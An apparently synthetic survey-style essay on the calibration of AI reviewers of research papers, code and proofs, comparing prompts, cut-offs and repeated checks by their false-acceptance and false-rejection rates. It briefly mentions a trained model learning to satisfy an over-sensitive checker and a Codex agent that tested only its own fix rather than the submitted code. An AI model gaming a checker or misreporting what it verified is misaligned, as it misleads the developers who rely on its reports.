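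Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same sensitivity as Opus under the standard prompt, but the same instruction pushed it well past the middle, and its Macro F1 fell from 65.2 to 46.6. GPT-5.4 started near the middle and fell from 69.6, the highest score any model reached under either prompt, to 29.4. An operator who wanted a balanced reviewer would have done just as well using GPT-5.4 without the strict default.

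Strict Opus caught about 202 more unsound proposals and rejected about 197 more sound ones, so it is the better reviewer only if a false acceptance is at least about as bad as a false rejection. If a tenth of proposals were unsound, the strict prompt would catch 44 more unsound proposals and reject 277 more sound ones for every 1,000 reviewed. A false acceptance would then have to be more than six times as bad as a false rejection for the strict prompt to be better.

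The base rate also affects the average score, because rejecting by default scores better when most proposals deserve rejection. Across the twelve models, the strict prompt lowered mean Macro F1 from 54.9 to 51.1 on the full set, where 42% of proposals were unsound. It raised the mean from 48.9 to 56.5 on the 327 expert-labelled proposals, of which about 74% were unsound.

Some of the leniency under the standard prompt came from how models weighed flaws they had already found. One proposal claimed that its method would save computation but listed no measurements of how much computation it used. GPT-5.4 pointed out this omission and called it important, but still rated the proposal "high" because, as an adjudicator, it did not consider the flaw enough to overturn acceptance.

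### Moving a score cut-off instead

A strict default for AI reviewers of research goes back at least to *The AI Scientist* (2024), in which Lu, Lu and colleagues described a system that generated ideas, ran experiments, wrote papers and then reviewed them. The reviewer was instructed to be "critical and cautious" and, if a paper was bad or it was unsure, to "give it bad scores and reject it". The models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because Lu and colleagues compared the verdicts written under this prompt with verdicts based on the same reviewers' scores.

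Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022, using the conference's decisions as the right answers. Each review contained an accept-or-reject verdict and an overall score. For the second set of results, they ignored the verdict and accepted every paper that reached a chosen score.

| Reviewer | False acceptance, own verdict | False rejection, own verdict | Cut-off | False acceptance, cut-off | False rejection, cut-off |
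|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 95% | 0% | 8 | 20% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1% | 94% | 6 | 22% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, shown one sample review | 4% | 76% | 6 | 31% | 39% |

Given the same instruction to reject when unsure, Sonnet accepted nearly everything and GPT-4o-mini rejected nearly everything. But with cut-offs of 8 for Sonnet and 6 for GPT-4o-mini, their error rates were almost identical, and both had a sensitivity (d') between 0.5 and 0.6. They differed mainly in how they used the scale and where they set the threshold for acceptance, and the operator could correct both without changing the prompt.

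A cut-off has other advantages over a worded default. One set of reviews gives the error rates for every cut-off, whereas each new wording requires a new run. Changing the cut-off also cannot alter how the model reads the paper, because the review already exists. But the cut-off has to suit the model, since a cut-off of 6 would have left Sonnet far too lenient. A cut-off chosen on the same papers used to test it will also tend to perform worse on new ones.

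The result also depends on the measure. Moving GPT-4o's cut-off to 6 lowered its accuracy from 70% to 66% but raised its balanced accuracy from 60% to 65%. ICLR had rejected 59% of the papers in the test, so a reviewer that leaned heavily towards rejection scored well on accuracy.

A cut-off can be only as precise as the scores it is applied to. Ho and colleagues tested cut-offs with ScholarEval, a system that looks up related papers and then scores a proposal's methods from 0 to 10. On 350 proposals, a cut-off of 6 rejected nothing. A cut-off of 7 rejected 2.9% of the unsound proposals and 0.8% of the sound ones, and a cut-off of 8 rejected 34.0% and 26.7%. Most of the useful range lay between 7 and 8.

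At a threshold of 8, ScholarEval had a Macro F1 of 53.6, compared with 47.5 for the standard prompt and 44.8 for the strict one on the same proposals. Ho and colleagues call it a modestly better classifier, but its error rates give a sensitivity (d') of only about 0.2, compared with 0.6 and 0.7 for the two prompts. Like strict Opus, it scored well because its errors were more balanced. The sample had only 103 unsound proposals, so the gap in sensitivity could be due to chance, but there is no sign that reading the literature made the system better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

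A later version of the AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), has an automated reviewer that matches people overall but makes the opposite errors. It writes five reviews and then makes a final decision in the role of area chair. On 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, it had a false acceptance rate of 45% and a false rejection rate of 17%. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, the rates were 52% and 17%.

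Yamada and colleagues compare these results with a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference that measured how consistently human reviewers decide. The humans had a false acceptance rate of 17% and a false rejection rate of 52%, while the AI reviewer's rates on the 2025 papers were the reverse, 52% and 17%. Both had a balanced accuracy of 66% and a d' of about 0.9, but the humans were more inclined to reject. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two groups judged different papers. Even so, a conference that replaced such human reviewers with this AI would accept far more weak papers.

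### Tough reviewers, lenient personas and a symmetrical rule

Telling a model to be tough can change its scores greatly while changing few of its decisions. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5-mini rate 991 ICLR papers under several instructions. The usual prompt supplied a reference paper for each score and asked the model to be critical. The tough version asked it to review like the harshest member of a top programme committee and to "assume that most submissions are mediocre or flawed" unless they clearly showed exceptional merit. The tough prompt therefore combines a claim that most papers are weak with a burden of proof on each paper.

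| Instruction | Rated 3 | Rated 5 | Rated 6 | Rated 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt with reference papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% |
| No reference papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% |
| Tough reviewer | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% |

Under the tough instruction, the share of papers rated 8 fell from 50% to 7%, but the share rated 6 or more fell only from 82% to 80%, because the model moved most of its 8s down to 6. The instruction would therefore have made almost no difference at a conference that accepted papers rated 6 or more, but would have cut acceptances by about 86% at one that accepted only papers rated 8.

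Zhu and colleagues give no error rates for the tough reviewer, but the table shows that it gave a 6 or an 8 to at least about 300 of the 500 papers ICLR had rejected. It rated only about 200 papers below 6, so about 300 rejected papers would remain even if ICLR had rejected all of those 200. With the usual prompt and a lower cut-off of 5, the model let through 479 of the 500.

Explicitly biased personas gave nearly every paper the same verdict. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a range of reviewing styles on 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions. The "critical" persona favoured rejection, the "permissive" one favoured acceptance, and the default one was neutral. Balanced accuracy was 50.1% for the critical persona and 50.3% for the permissive one, where giving every paper the same verdict would score 50%. The neutral persona reached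 71.5%. The model could therefore distinguish good papers from bad ones reasonably well, but a strong enough instruction in either direction kept its verdicts from reflecting that ability.

Sahu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's threshold can change during a review. After reading a rebuttal that another AI agent wrote for the authors, the reviewers accepted more papers, including more that ICLR had rejected. The F1 score of the persona that focused on experiments fell from 70.7 to 60.4. Sahu and colleagues suspect that the models were deferring to the authors. A default set at the start of the prompt may therefore affect decisions less once the reviewer has read one side's arguments.

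Not every prompt puts the burden on the author. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt adapted from Agents4Science 2025, a conference that experimented with AI authors and reviewers. It tells an unsure reviewer to reject a paper it thinks is bad and accept one it thinks is good. This rule puts the burden on neither side, because the reviewer follows its own leaning, as under a standard of proof of .5. But the same prompt also demands "incredibly high standards" and says that only the best papers get in.

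That demand did not produce strict scores. On a scale where 6 is just above the acceptance threshold, GPT reviewers averaged 7.3 and Claude reviewers 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. Baumann and colleagues did not run the prompt without the symmetrical rule, so its own effect is unknown.

A stricter cut-off would correct the inflated average but not the ranking of the papers, and the AI scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the human ones. Baumann and colleagues also found that, for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with both human and AI-written reviews, the average human score predicted the conference's decision with an AUC of .822, against .710 for the average AI score. The comparison may favour people, since the committee saw the human scores before deciding. Authors can also undermine a fixed cut-off by tailoring papers to the AI reviewer. When a model rewrote papers this way, without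 any new research, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points.

### Telling a reviewer what to check

A longer prompt can improve a reviewer if it explains how to look for errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. They compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with a 978-line prompt on how to check mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency. The models acted as critics, so the results concern individual flaws and not verdicts on whole papers.

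| Model | Planted errors found, astrophysics | Planted errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% → 61.3% | 63.9% → 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% → 53.3% | 43.9% → 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% → 37.3% | 11.1% → 51.1% |

A critic could find more errors just by reporting more flaws, so Zubeldia and colleagues also had the models review clean copies of the papers. A panel of AI models, aided by calculation software, decided which reported flaws were false alarms. On astrophysics papers, the long prompt lowered the share of false alarms for GPT-5.5 from 8.7% to 3.4% but raised it for Claude from 1.0% to 5.2%. On machine learning papers, it raised the share for all three models, to between 11.5% and 22.7%.

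The number of false alarms can fall even as their share of reported flaws rises. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 went from 12 false alarms among 131 reported flaws on the clean machine-learning papers to 9 among 69. The share rose from about 9% to 13% because the prompt roughly halved the general complaints, which are rarely wrong. A lower threshold for complaining cannot explain why GPT-5.5 found more of the planted errors while raising fewer false alarms.

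The clearest improvement came from Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs. With the model and tools unchanged, the long prompt raised its detection rate by 32 points on astrophysics and 39 on machine learning, and lowered the share of false alarms in both fields. The long prompt led the agent to write and run 21 Python scripts to check results in the astrophysics papers, while it wrote none with the one-sentence prompt.

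The gains were uneven across types of error, and the systems were least reliable on mathematics. Among the more capable systems, 30% of the mathematical flaws reported in clean astrophysics papers were false alarms, as were 67% of those reported in clean machine-learning papers. The false-alarm rate for general issues was 3%. A pipeline that rejects a paper over any reported flaw would therefore reject many sound papers because of false alarms about their mathematics.

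## Code critics and the trade between missed bugs and false alarms

An AI critic of code is easier to check than a critic of research papers, because people can often run the program to see whether a reported bug is real. Two measures of a code critic's performance are recall, the share of real bugs it reports, and precision, the share of its reports that describe real bugs. A critic that flagged every line would have perfect recall but very low precision, and developers would soon stop reading its comments.

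### How CriticGPT learned to find bugs

OpenAI trains its assistants partly on ratings from human contractors, who sometimes miss mistakes in the answers they rate. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 built to help them. It takes a question and ChatGPT's answer, and writes comments on the passages it flags as faulty.

To train CriticGPT, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then rated three AI critiques of the altered code alongside a critique made from their own descriptions. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

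Inserting the bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for. When they compared critiques of unaltered code, they often disagreed about which was better, and critics trained only on such code did much worse. But the inserted bugs also meant that most of the code CriticGPT trained on contained a bug, which may have biased it toward reporting one. Both main test sets also consisted of code with known bugs, so the study doesn't report how often CriticGPT rejects correct programs.

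CriticGPT's review of one program shows its strengths and weaknesses. The program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called /safedir. It checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it could also open files in a similarly named folder. CriticGPT caught this security hole, but it also flagged a far less serious issue, that the program opened files only for reading.

Contractors generally preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For bugs that people had already found in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. For the inserted bugs, they preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The AI critics caught more of the inserted bugs than the human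 reviewers did, but they also reported more problems that didn't exist.

### Setting the price of a comment

McAleese and colleagues found that critics caught more bugs when they made more claims, and also raised more false alarms. They therefore added a search that let them choose the balance without retraining the model. The search forces CriticGPT to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, generates four versions, keeps the best two and extends each with a further comment. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, and it picks the one with the highest total of

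reward score + λ × number of comments

The reward score is the reward model's estimate of the critique's quality, and λ is a number the operator sets. If one critique has one more comment than another, the longer one wins if the extra comment lowers the reward score by less than λ. Raising λ therefore lets weaker comments through, so it works like lowering the standard of proof for each comment. McAleese and colleagues tried four values of λ, which gave critiques with an average of two, three, four and five comments, and normally used the value that gave four.

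Higher values of λ made the critiques more comprehensive but added more invented problems and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training an assistant. Finding out would have meant collecting separate ratings for each setting and training a model on them, which was too expensive.

Training CriticGPT had a different effect from changing λ. Without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, on bugs that people had found in real answers. A lower threshold for commenting could not have produced both gains. Compared with the fully trained ChatGPT, it was more precise but sometimes less comprehensive, which could be mostly a difference in threshold.

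Human-model teams improved the balance further. Contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints, though still more than critiques by unaided humans. CriticGPT alone did not achieve as good a combination at any value of λ. Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided humans 60.4% of the time.

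McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. Part of the difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. In the other 76% of cases, the reported problem was either not real or too minor to lower the rating much.

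The critics did not help with every task. Contractors who saw two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem were not significantly better at picking the working one when they had critiques from an early version of the critic.

### When a comment is worth a developer's time

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By late 2025, OpenAI was using it on every proposed change to its own code. The researchers chose somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers ignore or switch off a tool that wastes their time.

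They express the aim as a formula for the value of a comment:

P(correct) × S − V − P(incorrect) × F

S is the cost that a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking the comment, and F is the further damage that a false alarm does. The developer pays V whether or not the comment turns out to be right. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, it is worth posting when

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0

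Moving the terms without p to the right gives p × (S + F) > V + F, and therefore

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

If checking took no time, this would be the cost rule for rejecting flawed work, with S as the loss from a missed bug. But if checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20, the reviewer needs a different level of confidence for each size of bug.

| Time saved by catching the bug | Comment if the probability of a real bug is above |
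|---|---|
| 1,000 minutes | 3% |
| 100 minutes | 25% |
| 40 minutes | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 5 minutes | Never |

No single confidence threshold suits all these bugs. A reviewer that commented only when it was at least 50% sure would not report a 40% chance of a bug that would waste 1,000 minutes, but would report a 60% chance of one that would waste 15. Comments that save less time than they take to check are never worth posting, even when they are certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

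Checking a comment can also take much longer than 10 minutes. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalls dismissing comments on old code and discovering only after an hour's work that Codex had been right. If V is 60 minutes instead of 10, the threshold for the 100-minute bug rises from 25% to 67%. A reviewer could lower the threshold again by supplying evidence that is quick to check, such as an input that makes the program fail.

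This difficulty also affects how precision is measured. Authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. If those were exactly the correct comments, then with V at 10 and F at 20, a correct comment would have to save at least 37 minutes on average for the reviewer to be worthwhile. But an author may dismiss a correct comment, as Trębacz did at first, or make a trivial change to satisfy the reviewer. The response rate is therefore only a rough guide to precision, and it doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out the bugs that the reviewer missed.

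A precise reviewer can also give false reassurance. If it reports only serious problems that it is fairly sure of, a review without comments does not mean the code is sound. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat such a review as a guarantee.

### Changing the guidelines or supplying information

Trębacz and colleagues changed the reviewer's balance between precision and recall by giving it different guidelines. These ranged from "share as many findings as possible", which favours recall, to "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues", which favours precision. Trębacz describes the same trade-off in GPT-5, which reports very many issues when asked for all of them but loses much of its precision. We would expect this pattern if the guidelines mainly changed the threshold for commenting.

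GPT-5 found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read all of a project's code and run programs than when it saw only the proposed change. Training also helped, giving GPT-5.1-Codex higher precision and recall than GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that experienced engineers judged comments from GPT-5-Codex, an earlier trained version, less likely than GPT-5's to be incorrect or unimportant.

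The product's default favours precision. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, the reviewer posts only issues with priority P0 or P1 on GitHub, so that developers can concentrate on serious risks. A team can change this with instructions in an AGENTS.md file. For teams that want typos in documentation flagged, OpenAI suggests "Treat typos in docs as P1". In the formula, this instruction raises S only for typos, which makes it much more specific than "be stricter".

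Other instructions give the reviewer information it could not otherwise have. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives the example of a developer renaming an internal message. The change looks harmless, but another service listens for the old name and would stop receiving the message. A rule in AGENTS.md can specify that the name has to stay. In OpenAI's main test of such rules, the reviewer reported 98% of the violations it was supposed to find when it had the rules and 58.3% when it did not.

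Srikanth's test also included clean changes and permitted exceptions to see whether the rules caused unnecessary comments. The article gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgement rather than a greater readiness to comment. Broad rules created noise, while narrow rules that described both the danger and a safe alternative worked better. Zubeldia and colleagues' long prompt for reviewing papers also improved results by telling critics how to check for errors.

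### Why a checker used in training should lean the other way

OpenAI also uses automated checks when it trains models to write code, and there it prefers high recall. Trębacz and colleagues consider over-sensitivity acceptable in these checkers. The formula helps explain why. V is close to zero because no developer has to read each report, and F is small because a single false alarm affects only one of very many training examples. If V were zero and F only 5 minutes, the threshold for the 100-minute bug would fall from 25% to about 5%.

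During training, the checker can also see details about the task that a deployed reviewer lacks, so it can check the code against precise instructions. A deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer meant, and if it guesses wrong, it may report a deliberate choice as a bug.

False alarms still do harm in training. A model rewarded for satisfying an over-sensitive checker may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, because the checker flags such code less often. If the checker keeps making the same mistake, more training will reinforce the habit instead of averaging it out. Trębacz and colleagues therefore train the deployed reviewer as a separate task instead of deploying the checker itself.

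### Asking a reviewer to explain and fix the code

A reviewer can acquire a default even if nobody has told it what to do when unsure. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had five models judge whether short Python programs met a written requirement. They used 737 pairs of correct and buggy programs from the public benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. They prompted the models for a yes-or-no verdict alone, for a verdict with an explanation, or for a verdict followed, if the answer was no, by an explanation and a corrected program.

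The third prompt made GPT-4o reject far more correct code. On HumanEval, its false rejections rose from 43 to 120 out of 164, while its false acceptances fell from 4 to 0. With equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, that trade is worthwhile only if accepting a buggy program is at least 19 times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

Averaged over the five models and three benchmarks, false rejection rose from 41.9% to 60.7% and false acceptance fell from 11.5% to 7.9% when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. These averages give a sensitivity (d') of about 1.4 for the plain verdict and 1.1 for the longer prompt, so there is no sign that explaining and fixing made the models better at telling correct code from buggy code. The criterion (c) moved further towards rejection, from about −0.5 to −0.8.

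The format might produce this lean because it requires more work only after a "no", which could suggest that "no" is the expected answer. Jin and Chen did not test that explanation. The effect also varied between models. Asking Mistral Small 3.1 for an explanation alone lowered its false rejection rate on HumanEval from 35.9% to 31.1% and raised its false acceptance rate from 6.7% to 14.6%.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 rejections of supposedly correct programs by the reason the models gave. In 48% of them, the reason was an alleged logic error, often without an input that would show the failure. Another 14% were based on a requirement that was not in the task, 13% on an alleged boundary error, such as using "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and 12% on a misreading of the requirement. These figures assume that the programs were correct, but some were not.

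### How wrong labels inflated the rejections

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag scored their verdicts against the original labels, audited those labels by running the programs against stronger tests, and then examined disputed programs by hand. The audited set also included Java translations of the HumanEval programs. Each table cell gives the result for the plain verdict, then for the explain-and-fix prompt, with d' and c calculated from the error rates.

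| Models and labels | False rejection | False acceptance | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% → 60.7% | 11.5% → 7.9% | 1.4 → 1.1 | −0.5 → −0.8 |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% → 20.3% | 6.8% → 5.6% | 2.5 → 2.4 | −0.2 → −0.4 |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% → 16.0% | 1.0% → 0.8% | 3.6 → 3.4 | −0.5 → −0.7 |
| Farrag's six models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% → 5.9% | 1.0% → 0.8% | 4.1 → 4.0 | −0.3 → −0.4 |

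Wrong labels explain only part of the gap between the two studies. The largest drop, from 41.9% to 14.9% for the plain verdict, occurred with the labels unchanged. The newer models are probably better reviewers, but Farrag also used different sampling settings and a different system prompt, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes caused the drop.

The labels had several faults. The test code for MBPP defined three checks for each task but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. MBPP's 533 pairs also came from only 91 tasks, and each supposedly correct program appeared in about six pairs on average. Eight of these programs failed stronger tests and together appeared 46 times. A reviewer that correctly rejected one of the eight could therefore have that decision counted as a false rejection several times.

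One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given input. Its example gives 4 for an input of 5, but 4 factorial is 24, which is not divisible by 5. The official solution also wrongly returns 6 for an input of 7. A reviewer that noticed the error and rejected the program would have scored worse than one that overlooked it.

Wrong labels also inflated false acceptance. More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompt told reviewers to ignore. Once Farrag corrected the indentation, 28 of them were identical to official solutions with no known defect. If a reviewer followed the prompt and accepted these programs, each acceptance counted as a false one under the original labels.

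Farrag later found inputs that broke 79 of the 424 programs still labeled correct after the audit. Farrag checked programs that reviewers had rejected under the longer prompt and newly confirmed 39 defects, 29 of which a reviewer had already named.

These hidden defects inflated both the overall rate of false rejection and the measured effect of the prompt. On the audited labels, the longer prompt produced a net 136 extra rejections among 2,537 pairs of verdicts. On the adjudicated labels, it produced about 46 among 2,082 pairs, a rise of 2.2 percentage points. Roughly two thirds of the apparent increase therefore came from defective programs, where rejections that caught real bugs had been counted as errors.

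The adjudicated rates are probably somewhat too low, because Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected, and some defective programs may still count as correct acceptances. The result also depends on what counts as a bug. If programs that fail only on extreme numbers count as correct, false rejection rises from 5.0% to 8.7%, an increase of 3.7 points instead of 2.2.

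The longer prompt raised the rate at which all six models rejected supposedly correct programs, by 2.6 to 8.3 percentage points on the audited labels. Most of the increase came from asking for an explanation, which alone raised the average rejection rate from 10.6% to 14.0%. The rate changed less for two stronger models that Farrag added later. It rose by 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 7.8 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

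The longer prompt has little benefit for a pipeline that uses only the verdict. If 10 of every 100 submissions are buggy, the adjudicated rates imply that both prompts catch about 9.9 of them, but the longer one rejects 5.3 correct programs, compared with 3.3 for the shorter one. The longer prompt is more useful to a developer who reads its explanations and proposed fixes. AI judges found that 99.5% of explanations of correctly rejected code identified the real defect, and 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the task's tests.

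### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen used the models' own fixes to reverse some false rejections. Their filter runs the original program and the proposed fix on the same tests. If the two behave identically, or if the original passes and the fix fails, the filter reverses the rejection. This cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP.

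The gain was smaller in Farrag's replication, where the filter reversed 62 of 195 false rejections of Python programs. This lowered the false rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6%, while the false acceptance rate rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. In 64 of the remaining rejections, the program and the fix gave different outputs on an input the requirement allowed. The requirement supported the fix in 57 of these cases and the original program in only 2, which is further evidence that many of the "false" rejections were right.

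A reviewer that can run code may still test the wrong program. Farrag also had OpenAI's Codex agent review the HumanEval programs. It accepted no buggy programs but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so a successful run did not show that the original had failed.

### Reasoning before the verdict

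AI reviewers of hardware code also tend to reject correct code more often than they accept buggy code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language that engineers use to design chips. Eleven of the models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but they rejected between 1.8% and 58.8% of the correct ones. Together, the 12 models made 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances.

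This lean toward rejecting code may come partly from Mahmud's prompt, which included the warning "Do not assume that syntactically valid code is functionally correct" but no warning against inventing faults. Every version of the single-module prompt included this warning, so its effect is unknown. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 5.5 was given the same warning and rejected only 2 of the 114 correct modules.

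Mahmud then asked the model to trace the module's behaviour step by step before giving a verdict, instead of giving a verdict followed by a short reason as in the usual prompt. Each cell in the table shows the result for the usual prompt first and the reason-first prompt second. The d' and c values are again calculated from the error rates.

| Model | False acceptance | False rejection | d' | c |
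|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% → 8.8% | 58.8% → 19.3% | 1.9 → 2.2 | −1.2 → −0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% → 14.0% | 53.5% → 18.4% | 1.9 → 2.0 | −1.0 → −0.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% → 3.5% | 38.6% → 15.8% | 2.1 → 2.8 | −0.8 → −0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% → 3.5% | 28.9% → 19.3% | 2.4 → 2.7 | −0.6 → −0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% → 36.0% | 41.2% → 28.9% | 0.9 → 0.9 | −0.2 → +0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% → 1.8% | 1.8% → 3.5% | 3.9 → 3.9 | +0.1 → −0.1 |

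With the new prompt, accuracy rose by 16 points for GPT-4.1, 12 for GPT-4.1 mini and 11 for Gemma 4. Gemma 4 rejected far fewer correct modules without accepting more buggy ones, so it got better at telling them apart. The two GPT-4.1 models mostly became more lenient. GPT-4.1 made 45 fewer false rejections and 8 more false acceptances. On equal numbers of correct and buggy modules, the new prompt is therefore better for GPT-4.1 only if missing a bug is less than about 5.6 times as bad as rejecting a correct module, and a chip designer might well consider it worse than that.

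Mahmud also tested the two parts of the change separately on these three models. Asking for the reason first, without the instruction to trace the behaviour, raised accuracy by about 8 points on average. Adding the tracing instruction but leaving the verdict first lowered it by about 1 point, although the answers became much longer. Reasoning written after a verdict can't change it. In 15 answers to the usual prompt, the reasoning supported the opposite of the verdict already given, and the reason-first prompt corrected all 15.

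Jin and Chen's longer prompt also put the verdict before the explanation, which may help explain why it did not improve judgement. GPT-4o contradicted itself 61 times in their experiment, and in 93% of those cases it rejected a program that its own explanation supported.

Mahmud's results also suggest that the very low false acceptance rates in studies of artificial bugs may not hold for real ones. On the same 42 designs, the 12 models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by AI models but only 9 of 504 made by changing a single operation in correct code. Farrag's rate of about 1% comes largely from planted bugs, so it may understate how often the same reviewers would miss natural ones. CriticGPT similarly learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among the bugs its contractors inserted.

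A reviewer can also achieve a low false acceptance rate by rejecting nearly everything. Mahmud had AI judges, with a human check on doubtful cases, compare the reviewers' explanations with the real defects. Across the models, 94% of correct rejections identified the actual bug. But Llama 3.3 labelled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy and correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

Asking the same model repeatedly did not remove the lean towards rejection. Mahmud took the majority verdict of five attempts from each of three models, and accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because all five attempts agreed on about 93% of the modules. Combining different models worked a little better. When Mahmud rejected a module only if both Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro called it buggy, the pair wrongly rejected 1 correct module and missed 4 bugs. When a module was rejected if either Claude Haiku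 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash called it buggy, that pair caught every bug but wrongly rejected 16 correct modules.

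## Proof graders that reject on a single reported error

Mahmud's strictest pair of code reviewers rejected a module if either model called it buggy. Many AI graders of mathematical proofs follow the same rule. It suits mathematics better than most fields because one invalid step leaves a proof's conclusion unestablished, whereas a research paper with one weak baseline may still be worth publishing. Graders can't rely on the final answer either, since a model can reach the right one through faulty reasoning. But the rule can also reject valid proofs, because graders report gaps that aren't there or that any mathematician would fill in without comment.

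An operator can put the burden of proof on a proof's author without writing "reject if unsure" into the prompt. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same grader several times on each proof and rejected the proof if any run reported an error. Under this voting rule, one reported error outweighs any number of approvals. The prompt can still be lenient, and theirs instructed each run to accept proofs with only minor, easily fixed slips.

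### Three ways to repeat a check

In simple pessimistic verification, the model checks the whole proof several times in parallel. In the vertical form, it goes through the proof once in detail, checking a few lines at a time with the full text shown for context. In the progressive form, it first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and drops the proof once a round finds an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and a proof with an obvious error usually needs only one.

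Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 300 solutions to Olympiad-level problems. People had graded the solutions out of 7, and only a 7 counted as correct. The 32% in the table follows from other scores they report, and d' and c are calculated from the error rates.

| GPT-5-mini | One check | Progressive, up to 7 checks |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | 32% | 16% |
| False rejection | 8% | 14% |
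| d' | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| c | +0.5 | 0.0 |

The progressive form halved false acceptance and nearly doubled false rejection. Most of this change reflects a stricter threshold, with at best a small gain in sensitivity. Some of the remaining false acceptances may occur because the labels counted a solution that lost one point for a minor slip as flawed, even though the grader was instructed to accept it.

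Huang and colleagues summarise the two error rates with a balanced F1 score, which is high only if a grader rejects most flawed proofs and accepts most sound ones. One check by GPT-5-mini scored 0.78 and cost 0.6 cents per proof. Twelve checks of the whole proof scored 0.87 for 7.1 cents, and the progressive form scored 0.85 for 1.4 cents. With the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, one check scored 0.52, twelve scored 0.77, and the progressive form scored 0.79 for less than a third of the cost of twelve checks.

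Majority voting over repeated checks hardly changed performance, regardless of the number of votes. If only two of five runs detect a subtle error, a majority vote accepts the proof, while the pessimistic rule rejects it.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Let h be the chance that one check rejects a flawed proof, and f the chance that it rejects a sound one. A flawed proof gets through only if all k checks miss the flaw. If the checks are independent, that happens with probability (1 − h)^k, so the chance of catching the proof is

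1 − (1 − h)^k

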